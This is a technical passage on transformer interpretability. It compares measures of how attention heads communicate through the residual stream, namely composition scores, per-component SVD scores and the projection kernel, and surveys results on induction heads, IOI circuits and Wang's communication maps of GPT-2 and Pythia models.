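The composition score also depends on the dimension of the subspaces. Suppose two heads have identical 64-dimensional subspaces and equal gains. Each of the 64 matching pairs of directions contributes (1/64)² to the squared score, which totals 1/64, so the score is 0.125. By chance the squared score would be 1/768. The projection kernel is 64 for identical subspaces and averages 5.33 by chance. The squared score and the projection kernel are therefore both 12 times their chance values, but a score of 0.125 doesn't look like perfect overlap on a scale from 0 to 1.

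A different denominator would give this pair a score of 1. Wang rejects it because it would also give a score of 1 to a writer and a reader that each use every direction of the stream equally. The ordinary formula gives such a pair exactly the chance value.

### Scoring one component at a time

Composition scores seemed to work in the small models that Elhage and colleagues studied. In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) tried them on GPT-2 small, using pairs of heads that earlier experiments had shown to interact. The scores were mostly noise, and the known pairs did not reliably score higher than random ones. Merullo and colleagues report that a 2024 study of how induction heads form, by Aaditya Singh and colleagues, also found the score extremely noisy in larger models.

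Merullo and colleagues got much clearer results by splitting a head's matrix into its 64 SVD components and scoring each one separately. For a component of the writer with output direction $u_\ell$, the gain appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the score and cancels:

$$C_\ell = \frac{\|R\,u_\ell\|}{\|R\|_F} \qquad\text{and}\qquad C^2 = \sum_\ell q_\ell\, C_\ell^2$$

The second equation, which follows from Wang's identity, shows how a whole-head score can hide a strong connection. Suppose a writer has 64 equal gains, one of its components scores 0.2, and the others score 0.036, the chance value. The strong component scores more than five times the chance value, but the whole head scores only 0.044.

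Merullo and colleagues label each component by its layer, head and rank, counting from zero. Component 8.6.2 belongs to an S-inhibition head, and its score with the name-mover head 9.9 was five standard deviations above the average for head 8.6's components and far above the score of head 8.6 as a whole. The highest of 64 scores drawn from a bell curve would typically be only about 2.4 standard deviations above the average. All four S-inhibition heads had one dominant component like this. Head 3.0, which detects repeated tokens, had two components whose V-composition scores with S-inhibition heads were far above the rest.

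This method did not reveal a similar low-dimensional connection for K-composition between previous-token heads and induction heads. These heads may still be connected, because the method works best when a message travels along one of the writer's singular directions. A message spread over 20 of them would raise each component's score only a little. The directions can also be unstable. If two gains are nearly equal, a slight change in the weights can mix their directions, so the score for either one alone means little.

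A high component score shows only that the reader could pick up that direction. Merullo and colleagues therefore deleted components from the weights and measured the effect on the model's behaviour.

### Comparing the measures on real heads

Yamagiwa and colleagues computed the composition score and the projection kernel for all pairs of heads in GPT-2 small. The rank correlation between the two measures was 0.89 for Q-composition, 0.84 for K-composition and 0.87 for V-composition. Among pairs in the top 3% on at least one measure, the correlations fell to −0.25, −0.11 and 0.19. So the two measures give broadly similar results for which pairs overlap little, but not for which overlap most.

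Part of this drop comes from how the pairs were selected. A pair is included if it is very high on one measure and low on the other, but not if it is moderately high on both. Even two measures that agree closely would correlate much more weakly within such a group. Still, many of the pairs in the top 3% by composition score alone had small projection kernels.

The gains explain much of the disagreement. The squared composition score for a pair of heads is a sum of 64 × 64 = 4,096 terms, and in many of the highest-scoring pairs, 10 to 100 of them make up most of the total. The terms of the projection kernel decrease more gradually, so no small group of directions dominates as much.

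To find out which measure is more useful, Yamagiwa and colleagues checked which one picks out heads with known functions. They labelled 36 of the 144 heads, 24 from the published IOI circuit and 12 others that attend to the previous token, act as induction heads or detect duplicates. For each measure, they took the 20 highest-scoring links for each of the three kinds of composition, once with the original weights and once with preprocessed weights, which produce the same outputs but have the fixed parts of layer normalisation merged in.

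| Among the top 60 links | Projection kernel | Composition score |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads labelled, original weights | 18 | 3 |
| Both heads labelled, preprocessed weights | 17 | 0 |
| At least one head labelled, original weights | 42 | 20 |
| At least one head labelled, preprocessed weights | 41 | 9 |

About four of 60 randomly chosen links would join two labelled heads, so by this test the composition score did no better than chance. Its results also depended heavily on preprocessing, while those of the projection kernel hardly changed. This counts against the composition score, because the preprocessed weights describe more accurately what the heads read from the stream and should in principle have given the better result.

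The kernel's top links included several from the IOI circuit. One runs from the S-inhibition head 8.10 to the queries of the name-mover head 9.6, and two others run from 8.10 to backup name movers, which take over when researchers ablate the main ones. None of these was among the top composition scores. The kernel also gave high ranks to more links from previous-token heads to induction heads than the composition score did. In a two-layer model with eight heads per layer, the kernel was large only between the strongest induction head and two previous-token heads. The composition score was large for only one of these pairs and was noisier elsewhere.

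Yamagiwa and colleagues also tested rankings of all the pairs. The next table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when labelled heads appear nearer the top of the ranking. For GPT-2 small, a random ranking would score roughly 0.25, the share of heads with labels. The simplified score applies the composition formula to the writer's output matrix and the reader's query, key or value matrix, instead of to the OV and QK products.

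| Model | Projection kernel | Composition score | Simplified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.395 | 0.265 | 0.303 |
| BLOOM-560M | 0.268 | 0.141 | 0.224 |
| Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct | 0.251 | 0.190 | 0.222 |

The simplified score closed about 30% to 65% of the gap between the other two. Much of the composition score's trouble therefore seems to come from the extra matrices in the products, such as the writer's value matrix, whose gains depend on what the writer reads and not only on where it writes. However, the simplified score has a flaw that the other two measures don't have. It can change when the coordinates of the 64 numbers inside a head are changed, even though the head still computes the same function.

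These tests favour the projection kernel, but they do not directly test communication. They count a link between two labelled heads as a success even if no experiment has shown that those heads interact. The kernel also misses some links that experiments have established. For example, its value is small between the outputs of duplicate-token heads and the keys of the S-inhibition heads.

For V-composition in GPT-2 small, the kernel scored 0.289, while two general measures of matrix similarity scored 0.409 and 0.428. The top links of those two measures were concentrated in the late layers. Labelled heads are more common there (13 of the 36 heads in the last three layers), so a measure can score higher just by ranking links involving late heads highly. All three models have fewer than a billion parameters, and the labels come mainly from a single task.

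### What each measure is for

| Measure | Question |
|---|---|
| Composition score | Do the directions the writer amplifies most match those the reader amplifies most? |
| Score of one SVD component | How strongly does the reader respond to this one output direction of the writer? |
| Projection kernel | How much of the writer's subspace lies within the reader's, however weakly they use it? |

For K-composition, the projection kernel also counts key directions that no query direction matches. The composition score gives these directions almost no weight because it uses the whole QK matrix. The kernel is therefore better for finding possible channels, while the composition score partly reflects whether those channels would affect the reader's attention.

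These measures all discard the overall size of the weights, so they don't estimate how much a writer contributes to a reader's input. In GPT-2 small, the norms of the OV matrices gradually increase with depth, so two pairs in different layers can have the same score but virtual weights of very different sizes. But dividing by the norms doesn't remove every effect of size. For V-composition, Yamagiwa and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.39 between the composition score and its denominator, so pairs with larger matrices tend to score lower.

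Another objection to the composition score is that stretching the residual stream would change it. But stretching would also change the projection kernel, and normalisation rules out such stretches.

### Three baselines

Whether a score of 0.05 is high depends on the baseline. Elhage and colleagues subtracted the average score for random matrices of the same shapes. This removes the overlap that any two matrices would have, but it doesn't show how much scores vary by chance. Random matrices also have fairly even gains, and chance scores vary more when gains are uneven.

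Wang's first baseline keeps the real gains and randomly rotates one side's directions. The average squared score is then exactly $1/d$, and its variance also has an exact formula:

$$\mathrm{Var}[C^2] = \frac{2}{(d-1)(d+2)}\Big(\sum_k p_k^2 - \frac{1}{d}\Big)\Big(\sum_\ell q_\ell^2 - \frac{1}{d}\Big)$$

The sum $\sum_k p_k^2$ is 1/64 for a head with 64 equal gains and 1 for a neuron. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of the squared score is only 2% of its average for two such heads, but about 141% for two neurons. Wang therefore converts each head pair's squared score to a *z-score*, the number of standard deviations it lies from the average expected by chance. This doesn't work well for neurons, because even two perpendicular neurons are only 0.7 standard deviations below the average.

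A high z-score can correspond to a small change in overlap. Wang gives the example of head 4.7 writing to head 8.10. This pair has a z-score of 15.7, which would almost never happen by chance, while perpendicular subspaces would have a z-score of −36. It follows from these two numbers that the pair's squared composition score is only about 44% above average, which means a composition score of about 0.043 instead of 0.036.

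Yamagiwa and colleagues derived a similar baseline for the projection kernel from random subspaces. For GPT-2 small, its mean is 5.33 and its standard deviation is 0.11, the same values Wang's formulas give for equal gains. When they compared the baseline with kernels for different kinds of weights, the closest match was the kernels between value subspaces and output subspaces, with the output subspace on the receiving side. This combination does not correspond to any kind of composition, and even its spread differed noticeably from the baseline's. They therefore warn against using the baseline for significance tests between kinds of weights, since trained subspaces can differ from random ones for reasons other than communication.

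Nearly half of the head pairs in GPT-2 small lie at least two standard deviations above Wang's rotation baseline, so it is of little use for choosing the strongest links. For that purpose, Wang compares each pair with other trained pairs that have the same kind of connection and the same distance between layers:

$$z = \frac{C - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

MAD is the median distance of the scores from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 makes it equal to the standard deviation when the scores follow a bell curve. Wang uses medians because a few very strong pairs would inflate the mean and standard deviation, making those pairs harder to detect.

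The rotation baseline tests whether training has aligned two components at all. Comparing them with other trained pairs of the same kind shows whether they are unusually well aligned, provided that most such pairs are not strongly aligned. Nearly every head reads the embedding, so this condition fails there and a strong link would look ordinary. Wang therefore compares links with the embedding only against random rotations, and does not single out any as exceptional.

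## What do small models show when every connection can be traced?

Researchers need baselines and z-scores for GPT-2 small because it has so many pairs of heads. A model with two attention layers, one head in each, and no MLPs has a single pair, so researchers can directly examine what the first head writes and what the second reads. Most work on such models concerns induction, which takes at least two layers when the earlier head has to pass the identity of the previous token to the later one.

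### Induction, step by step

Take the sequence "A B C A" after a special start token. An induction head should predict B.

The first-layer head attends from each position to the one before because its QK matrix matches each position vector with its predecessor. One matrix can do this at every position if the position vectors are sinusoidal, since a shift by one place is then a fixed rotation, as Elhage and colleagues note. The head then adds $\mathrm{OV}_1 e$ to the stream, where $e$ is the embedding of the previous token. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes this as copying the embedding after a remapping. The remapped copy has the same information but points in different directions, so it need not be confused with the current token's embedding, which is already in the stream.

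| Token at this position | Embedding subspace | First head's write subspace | Second head's write subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | start | start | – |
| A | A | start | – |
| B | B | A | – |
| C | C | B | – |
| A | A | C | B |

Leaving out position vectors, the stream at B is now $e_B + \mathrm{OV}_1 e_A$. The second head's key matrix reads the first head's write subspace, so the key at B represents A. At the final position, the query matrix reads the embedding subspace, so the query also represents A. The attention score between them, before the usual division, is

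$$e_A^{\top}\,\mathrm{QK}_2\,\mathrm{OV}_1\,e_A$$

The middle product is the virtual weight for K-composition. Induction works only if this product gives a high score when the tokens on its two sides are the same and a low score otherwise. If the match scores 5 after the division and the other four positions score 0, softmax gives B a weight of 0.97. The value matrix reads the embedding subspace at B, and the head adds $\mathrm{OV}_2 e_B$ to the stream at the final position. The unembedding turns this into a high logit for B.

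The key and value matrices read different parts of the same stream vector. If the key matrix read the embedding instead, the query would match the two A's, and the head would attend to them rather than to the B that followed the first A. If the value matrix also read the first head's output, the head would copy A along with B, and the unembedding would have to ignore the extra copy.

### The two-layer language model of 2021

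Elhage and colleagues found this mechanism in a two-layer language model with several heads per layer. They reported significant K-composition between one first-layer head and some second-layer heads, but no significant Q- or V-composition. The first-layer head attended mostly to the previous token, and less to the current token and the token two places back. Most other pairs composed less than random matrices of the same shapes would.

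These results came from the diagram with the Frobenius-norm error. The corrected diagram adds a second first-layer head that feeds two of the induction heads, so the model has more than one channel into them. The small effect of virtual heads on the loss separately supports the finding about V-composition, but Elhage and colleagues did not run a similar test for Q-composition.

Elhage and colleagues checked whether the keys attract attention to matching tokens or repel it, which composition scores can't show. They expanded the virtual weight into a table of attention scores between tokens and computed its eigenvalues. A positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens attracts attention to itself. They did the same for the OV matrices, where a positive eigenvalue means some combination of tokens raises its own logits. Nearly all the eigenvalues were positive in both tables for every induction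 head. This is good evidence for matching and copying but not proof, because a matrix with only positive eigenvalues can still lower some tokens' own scores.

The heads also worked on random tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are no help.

### Testing the simple account on web text

If the simple account were complete, an induction head would need only the previous-token head's output for its keys and only token embeddings for its queries and values. The Alignment Forum post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tests this in another two-layer model, which has eight heads per layer and no MLPs. The experimenters replaced every input that is unimportant under this account with the corresponding input from a different text, and measured the loss after tokens for which induction tends to be useful.

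The intact model had a loss of 0.160. Running the two induction heads entirely on the wrong text raised it to 0.213. The table shows how much of this increase the model recovered when the heads received only the inputs that an account allows. "All three" means that the restrictions were applied to keys, queries and values together.

| Restricted input | Simple account | Refined account |
|---|---|---|
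| Keys | 79% | 91% |
| Queries | 51% | 97% |
| Values | 90% | 97% |
| All three | 35% | 86% |

The queries fit worst because the current token's identity reaches them by several routes. Three first-layer heads attend largely to copies of the current token, wherever they occur. In this model the values contain no position information, so attending to an earlier copy of "Democratic" produces the same output as attending to the current one. The token's identity is therefore in both the embedding subspace and these heads' outputs, and the induction heads use both. The refined account includes the identity information from these heads and lets the keys and queries depend on the last three tokens rather than one.

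Even in a model with only 16 heads, training on ordinary text produces connections that involve more than one head writing and one head reading. The previous-token head matters a great deal, but the induction heads have also learned to use whatever else the first layer regularly adds to the residual stream.

### A model with four active subspaces

The mechanism is much cleaner in a model trained only on a task that requires it. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Tiberiu Muşat and others at ETH Zürich trained a model on sequences of eight item-label pairs followed by one of the items, whose label the model had to give. The pairs are new in every sequence, so the model can't memorise them. The model has two layers with one head each, a residual stream of 2,048 dimensions, and no MLPs or normalisation. Each of the 32 possible tokens and 32 positions has its own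 embedding vector.

Only four subspaces of the stream are ever active in this model. Each has up to 64 dimensions, one per token and one per position, so every direction has a plain meaning, such as "token 7, as copied by the first head".

| Active subspace | Vectors that span it | Main use after training |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | $e$ | first head matches adjacent positions; second head forms its query from the token |
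| First head's copies | $\mathrm{OV}_1 e$ | second head forms its keys from the token |
| Second head's copies of embeddings | $\mathrm{OV}_2 e$ | output layer reads the token |
| Second head's copies of the first head's copies | $\mathrm{OV}_2 \mathrm{OV}_1 e$ | little or none |

The number four comes from the architecture, since a vector can either pass through or skip each of the two heads, so an untrained model has the same four. The subspaces don't come from narrow projections, because each head is as wide as the stream and its matrices could read every direction. Most directions are inactive only because no input ever reaches them.

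Training determines which subspaces the later components use. When each layer's weights are written as tables over token and position directions, a single block dominates. In the first layer, this block links each position to the previous one. In the second, it links the current token to the same token in the first head's copies. The remaining entries are small, and the ETH researchers attribute some of them to random initialisation and noisy gradients. These tables give the attention scores and outputs for any possible input, so they explain all of the model's behaviour.

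This result proves that gradient descent can produce clean communication through subspaces of a shared sum. But the model had plenty of room, since its four subspaces need at most 256 of 2,048 dimensions and it has no MLP neurons adding their own outputs. Even random OV matrices would keep the copies nearly separate in a stream this wide. *Understanding the Language Model to Solve the Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Problem* (2024) similarly treats each layer's copies as stored in a new "buffer" if the OV matrices are random or mutually orthogonal. The residual stream of GPT-2 small is too crowded for this separation to be reliable.

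### How training builds the connection

To study training mathematically, the ETH researchers switched to a stream that appends outputs instead of adding them. They proved that, starting from zero weights and with suitably symmetric data, only 19 independent numbers can change during training, however large the model is. In experiments, only three grew large: the strength of the first head's attention to the previous token, the strength of the second head's match, and the strength with which the output layer reads the second head's copy. A model that could train only these three learned in almost the same way.

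The model learns the three connections in the reverse of the order it uses them. At first, both heads attend equally to everything, so the second head returns an average of the context, which contains a little of the correct label. The output layer learns to read this average. The second head can then improve because the untrained first head also leaves a weak trace of each item at later positions. The trace is strongest at the item's own label, where the average covers the fewest tokens. The first head learns to attend sharply to the previous token only after the second head has learned to match this trace.

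The signals are weaker when the context holds more pairs. The theory predicts that doubling the number of pairs makes learning take about four times as long, and experimental results matched this prediction. The proof of the order assumes that only the three connections can change and that all input vectors are perpendicular.

Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, measured the connection between two heads through the residual stream during ordinary training. Their model also had two layers with one head each, but it used layer normalisation and rotary position embeddings. It learned to continue a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens that appeared twice in a sequence. They took the first head's ten strongest write directions and the second head's ten strongest key directions, and computed the cosine of the smallest angle between the subspaces spanned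 by each set.

This overlap stayed close to its random starting level until about step 2,000, then rose sharply. At the same time, the model began to succeed on longer segments and on a different distribution of tokens. A single well-aligned pair of directions could raise this measure, but Song and colleagues got similar results when they averaged over the subspaces. A one-layer model learned only which tokens were common.

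The alignment doesn't always appear. When Song and colleagues drew the repeated segments from a pool of fewer than 740, the model failed to learn the general rule within 20,000 steps, and with small pools it memorised the segments instead. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) explains how memorising can delay induction. Once a model has memorised each common token's usual partner, the examples it can solve this way provide almost no gradient for learning induction. If 10% of queries use rare tokens and 10% of the rest have an unusual partner, the gradient falls to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 19% of its former size.

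In a model with three layers of one head each, any two heads can form the induction circuit. Musat and colleagues found that the initial weights determine which pair does, sometimes through connections outside the circuit that forms. The task therefore doesn't determine which subspaces the heads use to communicate. On a harder task with two successive lookups, the trained circuits also used a few extra directions that slightly reduced attention to irrelevant tokens. The theory assumes that different heads write to perpendicular subspaces, so it can't establish whether training would separate those subspaces in a crowded residual stream.

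### Two heads whose outputs are meant to mix

A very narrow stream allows a different solution. In *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, Rabin Adhikari trained models with an eight-dimensional stream on a symbolic version of the IOI task. Each sequence contains two names and repeats one of them, and the model must predict the other. With six names there are 60 possible sequences, and the models saw all of them in training, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that a model would handle new names.

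One layer with a single head could not solve the task and gave each of the two names a probability of about one half. One layer with two heads solved it perfectly. At the final position, the first head writes roughly the sum of the two names' vectors, and the second writes roughly the correct name minus the wrong one:

$$(c + w) + (c - w) = 2c$$

The wrong name cancels only approximately because the second head's output also has a component along the sum. In induction, the second head must distinguish the previous token from the current one, but here the unembedding uses only the total along each name's direction, so the heads' outputs don't have to be in separate subspaces.

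Adhikari also trained a model with two layers of one head each, then removed the first head's output from the second head's query, key and value inputs, one at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100% for queries, 93% for values and 27% for keys. This suggests that queries and values matter most, although the paper's abstract emphasises query-key interactions. A measure of subspace overlap could not have found the difference between the three inputs, because each head is as wide as the stream and its weights can read and write in all eight dimensions.

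Adhikari suggests that training produces such composition more easily than two perpendicular subspaces. The comparison is weak evidence for this because the two-layer model's heads are twice as wide, the one-layer model also reached perfect accuracy, and a solution that adds two outputs doesn't require perpendicular subspaces.

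## What does a map of every connection in a model show?

Researchers can check every connection in a model with two heads, but GPT-2 small has about 633 million pairs of a writer and a later reader. Wang scored all of them from the weights, then did the same for six other models. The largest, Pythia-6.9B, has 134 billion pairs. Wang calls the result for each model a *communication map*.

On the map, the embedding, position vectors, heads and neurons write to the residual stream. The heads' queries, keys and values, the neurons and the unembedding read from it. Each pair of a writing and a reading component has a coupling coefficient, which is the composition score applied to any two components.

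Computing the scores is cheap because the virtual weight between two heads never has to be written out. For K-composition from head $h$ to head $g$, the squared norm is

$$\|\mathrm{QK}_g\,\mathrm{OV}_h\|_F^2 = \mathrm{tr}\big(X^{\top} G_Q\, X\, G_V\big), \qquad X = W_K^g W_O^h$$

where $G_Q = W_Q^g (W_Q^g)^{\top}$, $G_V = W_V^h (W_V^h)^{\top}$ and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. In GPT-2 small, $X$, $G_Q$ and $G_V$ are all 64 × 64, and only the multiplication that produces $X$ involves the width of the stream. Wang built the whole map in 15 seconds for GPT-2 small and 11 minutes for Pythia-6.9B, on one consumer graphics card.

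### Overlap above and below chance

Wang first compared each pair of heads with the random-rotation baseline. The table gives the percentages of pairs that are at least two standard deviations above and below the average expected by chance.

| Model | K-composition, above / below | Q-composition, above / below | V-composition, above / below |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 55 / 34 | 61 / 27 | 25 / 65 |
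| GPT-2 medium | 54 / 28 | 62 / 20 | 25 / 58 |
| GPT-2 large | 63 / 23 | 70 / 15 | 32 / 51 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40 / 39 | 48 / 33 | 24 / 57 |
| Pythia-160M | 50 / 27 | 65 / 16 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55 / 14 | 52 / 12 | 27 / 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84 / 4 | 50 / 10 | 31 / 50 |

In an untrained model, only 2% to 3% of pairs fall on each side, as the baseline predicts. Training therefore changes how most pairs of heads are oriented towards each other.

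When overlap is below chance, the directions a writer amplifies most are closer to perpendicular to those the reader amplifies most than they would be if oriented at random. Wang calls such pairs *avoidant*, but the reader still picks up some of what the writer adds. In GPT-2 small, the median avoidant pair for V-composition has a z-score of −10, while fully perpendicular subspaces would give the pair of heads 4.7 and 8.10 a z-score of −36. If chance scores vary about as much for both pairs, the median avoidant pair's squared score is about 28% below the chance average. Its composition score is then about 0.031, compared with 0.036 at chance.

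In all seven models, more pairs have V-composition below chance than above it. This is consistent with Elhage and colleagues, who found no significant V-composition in a small language model. Wang describes the pattern as active suppression and leaves its cause open. But training could also produce this pattern without discouraging any connections. If it turns a head's output towards the unembedding or a few particular readers, that output overlaps less with readers of other directions.

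### How overlap varies with depth

For each pair of layers, Wang subtracted the share of head pairs that overlap less than chance from the share that overlap more than chance. In GPT-2 small, heads in layers 2 to 6 mostly overlap with heads one to three layers later. Heads in layers 7 to 11 mostly overlap less than chance with one another. Heads in layer 0 overlap less than chance with heads in layers 1 to 7, but strongly with heads in layers 10 and 11 and with the unembedding. Wang concludes that layer 0 writes output for use at the end of the network.

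Heads and neurons in every layer read the embedding more than chance would predict. For neurons, the difference between the two shares rises from 8% in layer 0 to 88% in layer 11. The last neurons may be reading the prediction that earlier layers have built up, rather than the original token. GPT-2 small uses the same matrix for its embedding and unembedding, as Yamagiwa and colleagues note, so the weights can't show which of the two a neuron reads. The same ambiguity affects the layer-0 heads. Their overlap with the unembedding could mean that they contribute directly to the prediction, or that they strengthen or cancel token embeddings for later layers to use.

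Heads in layers 1 and 2 read the position vectors more than chance would predict, while almost all other heads, including those in layer 0, read them less.

### When the pattern appears in training

The Pythia developers published their models' weights at many points during the 143,000 steps of training, so Wang could compute the same percentages over time.

| Model and step | K-composition, above / below | V-composition, above / below |
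|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, step 0 | 3 / 2 | 3 / 2 |
| Pythia-160M, step 1,000 | 61 / 0 | 15 / 7 |
| Pythia-160M, step 4,000 | 48 / 17 | 22 / 45 |
| Pythia-160M, step 143,000 | 50 / 27 | 21 / 63 |
| Pythia-2.8B, step 1,000 | 79 / 0 | 56 / 0 |
| Pythia-2.8B, step 4,000 | 80 / 2 | 46 / 9 |
| Pythia-2.8B, step 143,000 | 55 / 14 | 27 / 50 |

Above-chance overlap appears within the first thousand steps, and most below-chance overlap develops later. In Pythia-2.8B, 56% of pairs were above chance for V-composition at step 1,000, but only 27% were at the end of training, so many pairs lost their above-chance overlap. This may be because heads first learn to use a few common directions and later specialise. The percentages alone can't confirm this, because they don't show which directions changed.

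### Pairs of neurons

The coupling coefficient of two neurons is an absolute cosine that measures how much they overlap. Most of the 623 million pairs of neurons in GPT-2 small overlap no more than random directions would. Pairs that overlap more are rare, but far more common than expected by chance.

| Absolute cosine at least | Pairs expected by chance | Pairs found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 14 | 140,927 |
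| 0.23 | 0.07 | 78,861 |
| 0.30 | 0.00000001 | 26,100 |
| 0.50 | practically none | 2,066 |

The 140,927 pairs are about one in 4,400, and the largest cosine is 0.89. Wang calls a pair with a cosine of at least 0.5 a *wire*. The number of wires doesn't grow steadily with model size. GPT-2 large has 6,001, while Pythia-6.9B has 1,837, even though it has more than 200 times as many pairs of neurons as GPT-2 small.

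On ordinary text, the activations of wired neurons had a median absolute correlation of 0.31, against 0.03 for random pairs. This doesn't prove that the first neuron in a wire influences the second. Some neurons write in nearly the same direction they read from, so a later neuron that reads this direction would respond to the original signal even without the earlier neuron's contribution. Ablating the earlier neuron in each wire would distinguish between the two explanations, but Wang did not run this test.

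### Choosing which pairs to call connected

Nearly half of the head pairs in GPT-2 small score above the random-rotation baseline, so that baseline is too low for choosing which pairs to draw on the map. If most heads use some of the same directions, a pair can score well above chance without having any special connection. Wang therefore selects pairs with the second baseline, which is fitted to trained pairs of the same kind and layer distance.

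Efron developed this kind of baseline in *Large-Scale Simultaneous Hypothesis Testing* for fields such as genomics, where researchers test thousands of cases at once. With so many cases, they can estimate from the data how ordinary cases vary, and this variation may be considerably wider than theory predicts. Wang's version for the heads of GPT-2 small has 33 groups of pairs, each with its own median and spread.

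Wang then chose cutoffs by a standard procedure meant to keep false discoveries to at most 5% of the selected pairs. The cutoffs were about three standard deviations above the median, and 1,051 of 28,512 candidates passed. When Wang used an ordinary mean and standard deviation instead of medians, 61% of the selected connections disappeared.

The 5% refers to false discoveries, meaning pairs whose high scores fit the usual variation among trained pairs. Such a pair may still pass information from one head to the other, and so may many of the 27,461 pairs that Wang did not select. The rule finds pairs that overlap unusually strongly for their kind, so a channel that most heads share would not stand out.

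The choice of score also matters. Wang found that the share of head pairs with at least one selected connection rises from 6.4% for adjacent layers to 12.5% for layers 0 and 11, and concluded that communication is long-range. But Yamagiwa and colleagues observed that the composition score often favours widely separated heads, such as those in layers 1 and 11 for V-composition, more than the projection kernel does. Wang also judges each distance separately, so the rising share means that a larger share of distant pairs stand out from other pairs at the same distance, not that distant heads overlap more strongly on average.

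Yamagiwa and colleagues used the projection kernel to draw their own map of GPT-2 small, on which head 4.7 stands out as a hub. Its value subspace overlaps with the write subspaces of many earlier heads, and its write subspace overlaps with the read subspaces of many later ones. The head attends almost entirely from each position to itself, so it reads the stream there and writes a transformed copy back. It is unclear what this adds, since later heads could already read the same information from the stream.

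### Five communities of heads

Wang next looked for groups of heads with many connections among themselves. The selected connections join 133 of the 144 heads in GPT-2 small into one network with 717 links. The Louvain algorithm divided this network into five communities of 38, 30, 25, 21 and 19 heads, each spanning at least eight of the 12 layers.

The usual measure of such a division is *modularity*, the share of links that fall inside communities minus the share expected if the links were placed at random. For Wang's division it is 0.283. However, Guimerà, Sales-Pardo and Amaral, in *Modularity from Fluctuations in Random Graphs and Complex Networks*, showed that even random networks have high modularity, because a search through so many possible divisions will find one that fits the accidents of the links. For a random network with $S$ nodes and a probability $p$ that any two are linked,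 their approximate formula is

$$M = \left(1 - \frac{2}{\sqrt{S}}\right)\left(\frac{2}{pS}\right)^{2/3}$$

With 133 nodes and 717 links, $p$ is about 0.082 and $M$ is about 0.27. The comparison is rough because the formula ignores the extra weight Wang gives to pairs connected in more than one way, but the network is hardly more modular than a random one. Wang repeated the search with ten random seeds and got fairly similar divisions, but this doesn't show that the communities are real units of the model.

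The better evidence is that one community of 30 heads contains all five of the heads that Wang had identified as induction heads from their behaviour. Five heads chosen at random from the network would land in the same community only about once in 440 tries. The community also includes two of the three main name-mover heads. Head 4.11, which attends to the previous token, has the strongest K-composition of any writer with each of the five induction heads, as the standard account of induction predicts.

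### Freezing one community

To test whether this community carries out induction, Wang measured how much the model benefits from repetition. Each of 32 prompts consists of a start token, 128 random tokens and an exact copy of those tokens. The *induction gain* is the difference in average loss between the two blocks:

$$G = \text{loss on the first block} - \text{loss on the second block}$$

The model can't predict the random tokens in the first block, but it can predict the second block by copying the first. The intact GPT-2 small has a loss of 12.61 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms) on the first block and 0.21 nats on the second, a gain of 12.40 nats.

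Wang then froze sets of heads by fixing the averaged value vector inside each head at its mean. For comparison, Wang froze five random sets matched for the number of heads in each layer.

| Frozen heads | Number | Induction gain destroyed | Median for random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Five induction heads | 5 | 60.8% | 0.5% |
| Rest of the community | 24 | 13.5% | 5.6% |
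| Community without induction heads | 25 | 72.9% | 2.8% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% | 1.9% |

Freezing the whole community raised the loss on the second block to 11.76, so the model had almost stopped copying. It also raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.51 nats, which multiplies perplexity by about 1.7. The community therefore affects more than repeated random tokens, although copying also helps the model predict ordinary text.

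The comparison between 94.7% and 1.9% is weaker evidence for the community's boundary than it seems, because the random sets contained none of the community's heads, and therefore no induction heads. Any set that includes the five induction heads would probably destroy more than half of the gain. The row for the community without the induction heads is more informative. Freezing head 4.11 alone destroys 1.9% of the gain. Freezing the 24 other heads destroys 13.5%, which is not clearly more than chance, since one of their random sets destroyed 36.1%. Yet freezing all 25 together destroys 72.9%. The most likely explanation is that either 4.11 or some of the other heads can supply what the induction heads need, so most of the gain is lost only when all of them are frozen. Freezing 4.11 together with 24 random heads would test whether the map had identified the right backups, but Wang does not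 report this comparison.

Wang repeated the test in five other models, using the five strongest induction heads in each. In these tests, the random sets matched the community's size either in every layer or only in total.

| Model | Heads in community | Five induction heads | Whole community | Random, matched by layer | Random, matched by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 47 of 384 | 4.7% | 93.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% |
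| GPT-2 large | 184 of 720 | 3.6% | 108.5% | 20.3% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 32 of 144 | 63.7% | 101.3% | 97.1% | 63.5% |
| Pythia-160M | 25 of 144 | 60.0% | 86.2% | 27.4% | 6.9% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 443 of 1,024 | 41.3% | 97.1% | 90.5% | 2.9% |

A value above 100% means the loss ended up higher on the second block than on the first. The result replicates most clearly in GPT-2 medium. It does not replicate in GPT-Neo, where random sets do almost as much damage as the community, and Wang treats that model as a caveat rather than as evidence. In GPT-2 large, freezing the community raised the loss on ordinary text by 4.8 nats, so the model had lost much more than its ability to copy.

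In Pythia-2.8B, the community fills more than half of many layers, so the layer-matched sets had to include 222 of the community's heads. The size-matched sets avoid this overlap, and freezing 443 heads outside the community has almost no effect on copying. This is good evidence that the community matters, but it contains 43% of the model's heads, so identifying it doesn't narrow the search much.

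The small effect of the five induction heads in GPT-2 medium and large suggests that other heads can take over. Some of those may also be induction heads, because five is an arbitrary number and these models have many more heads than GPT-2 small.

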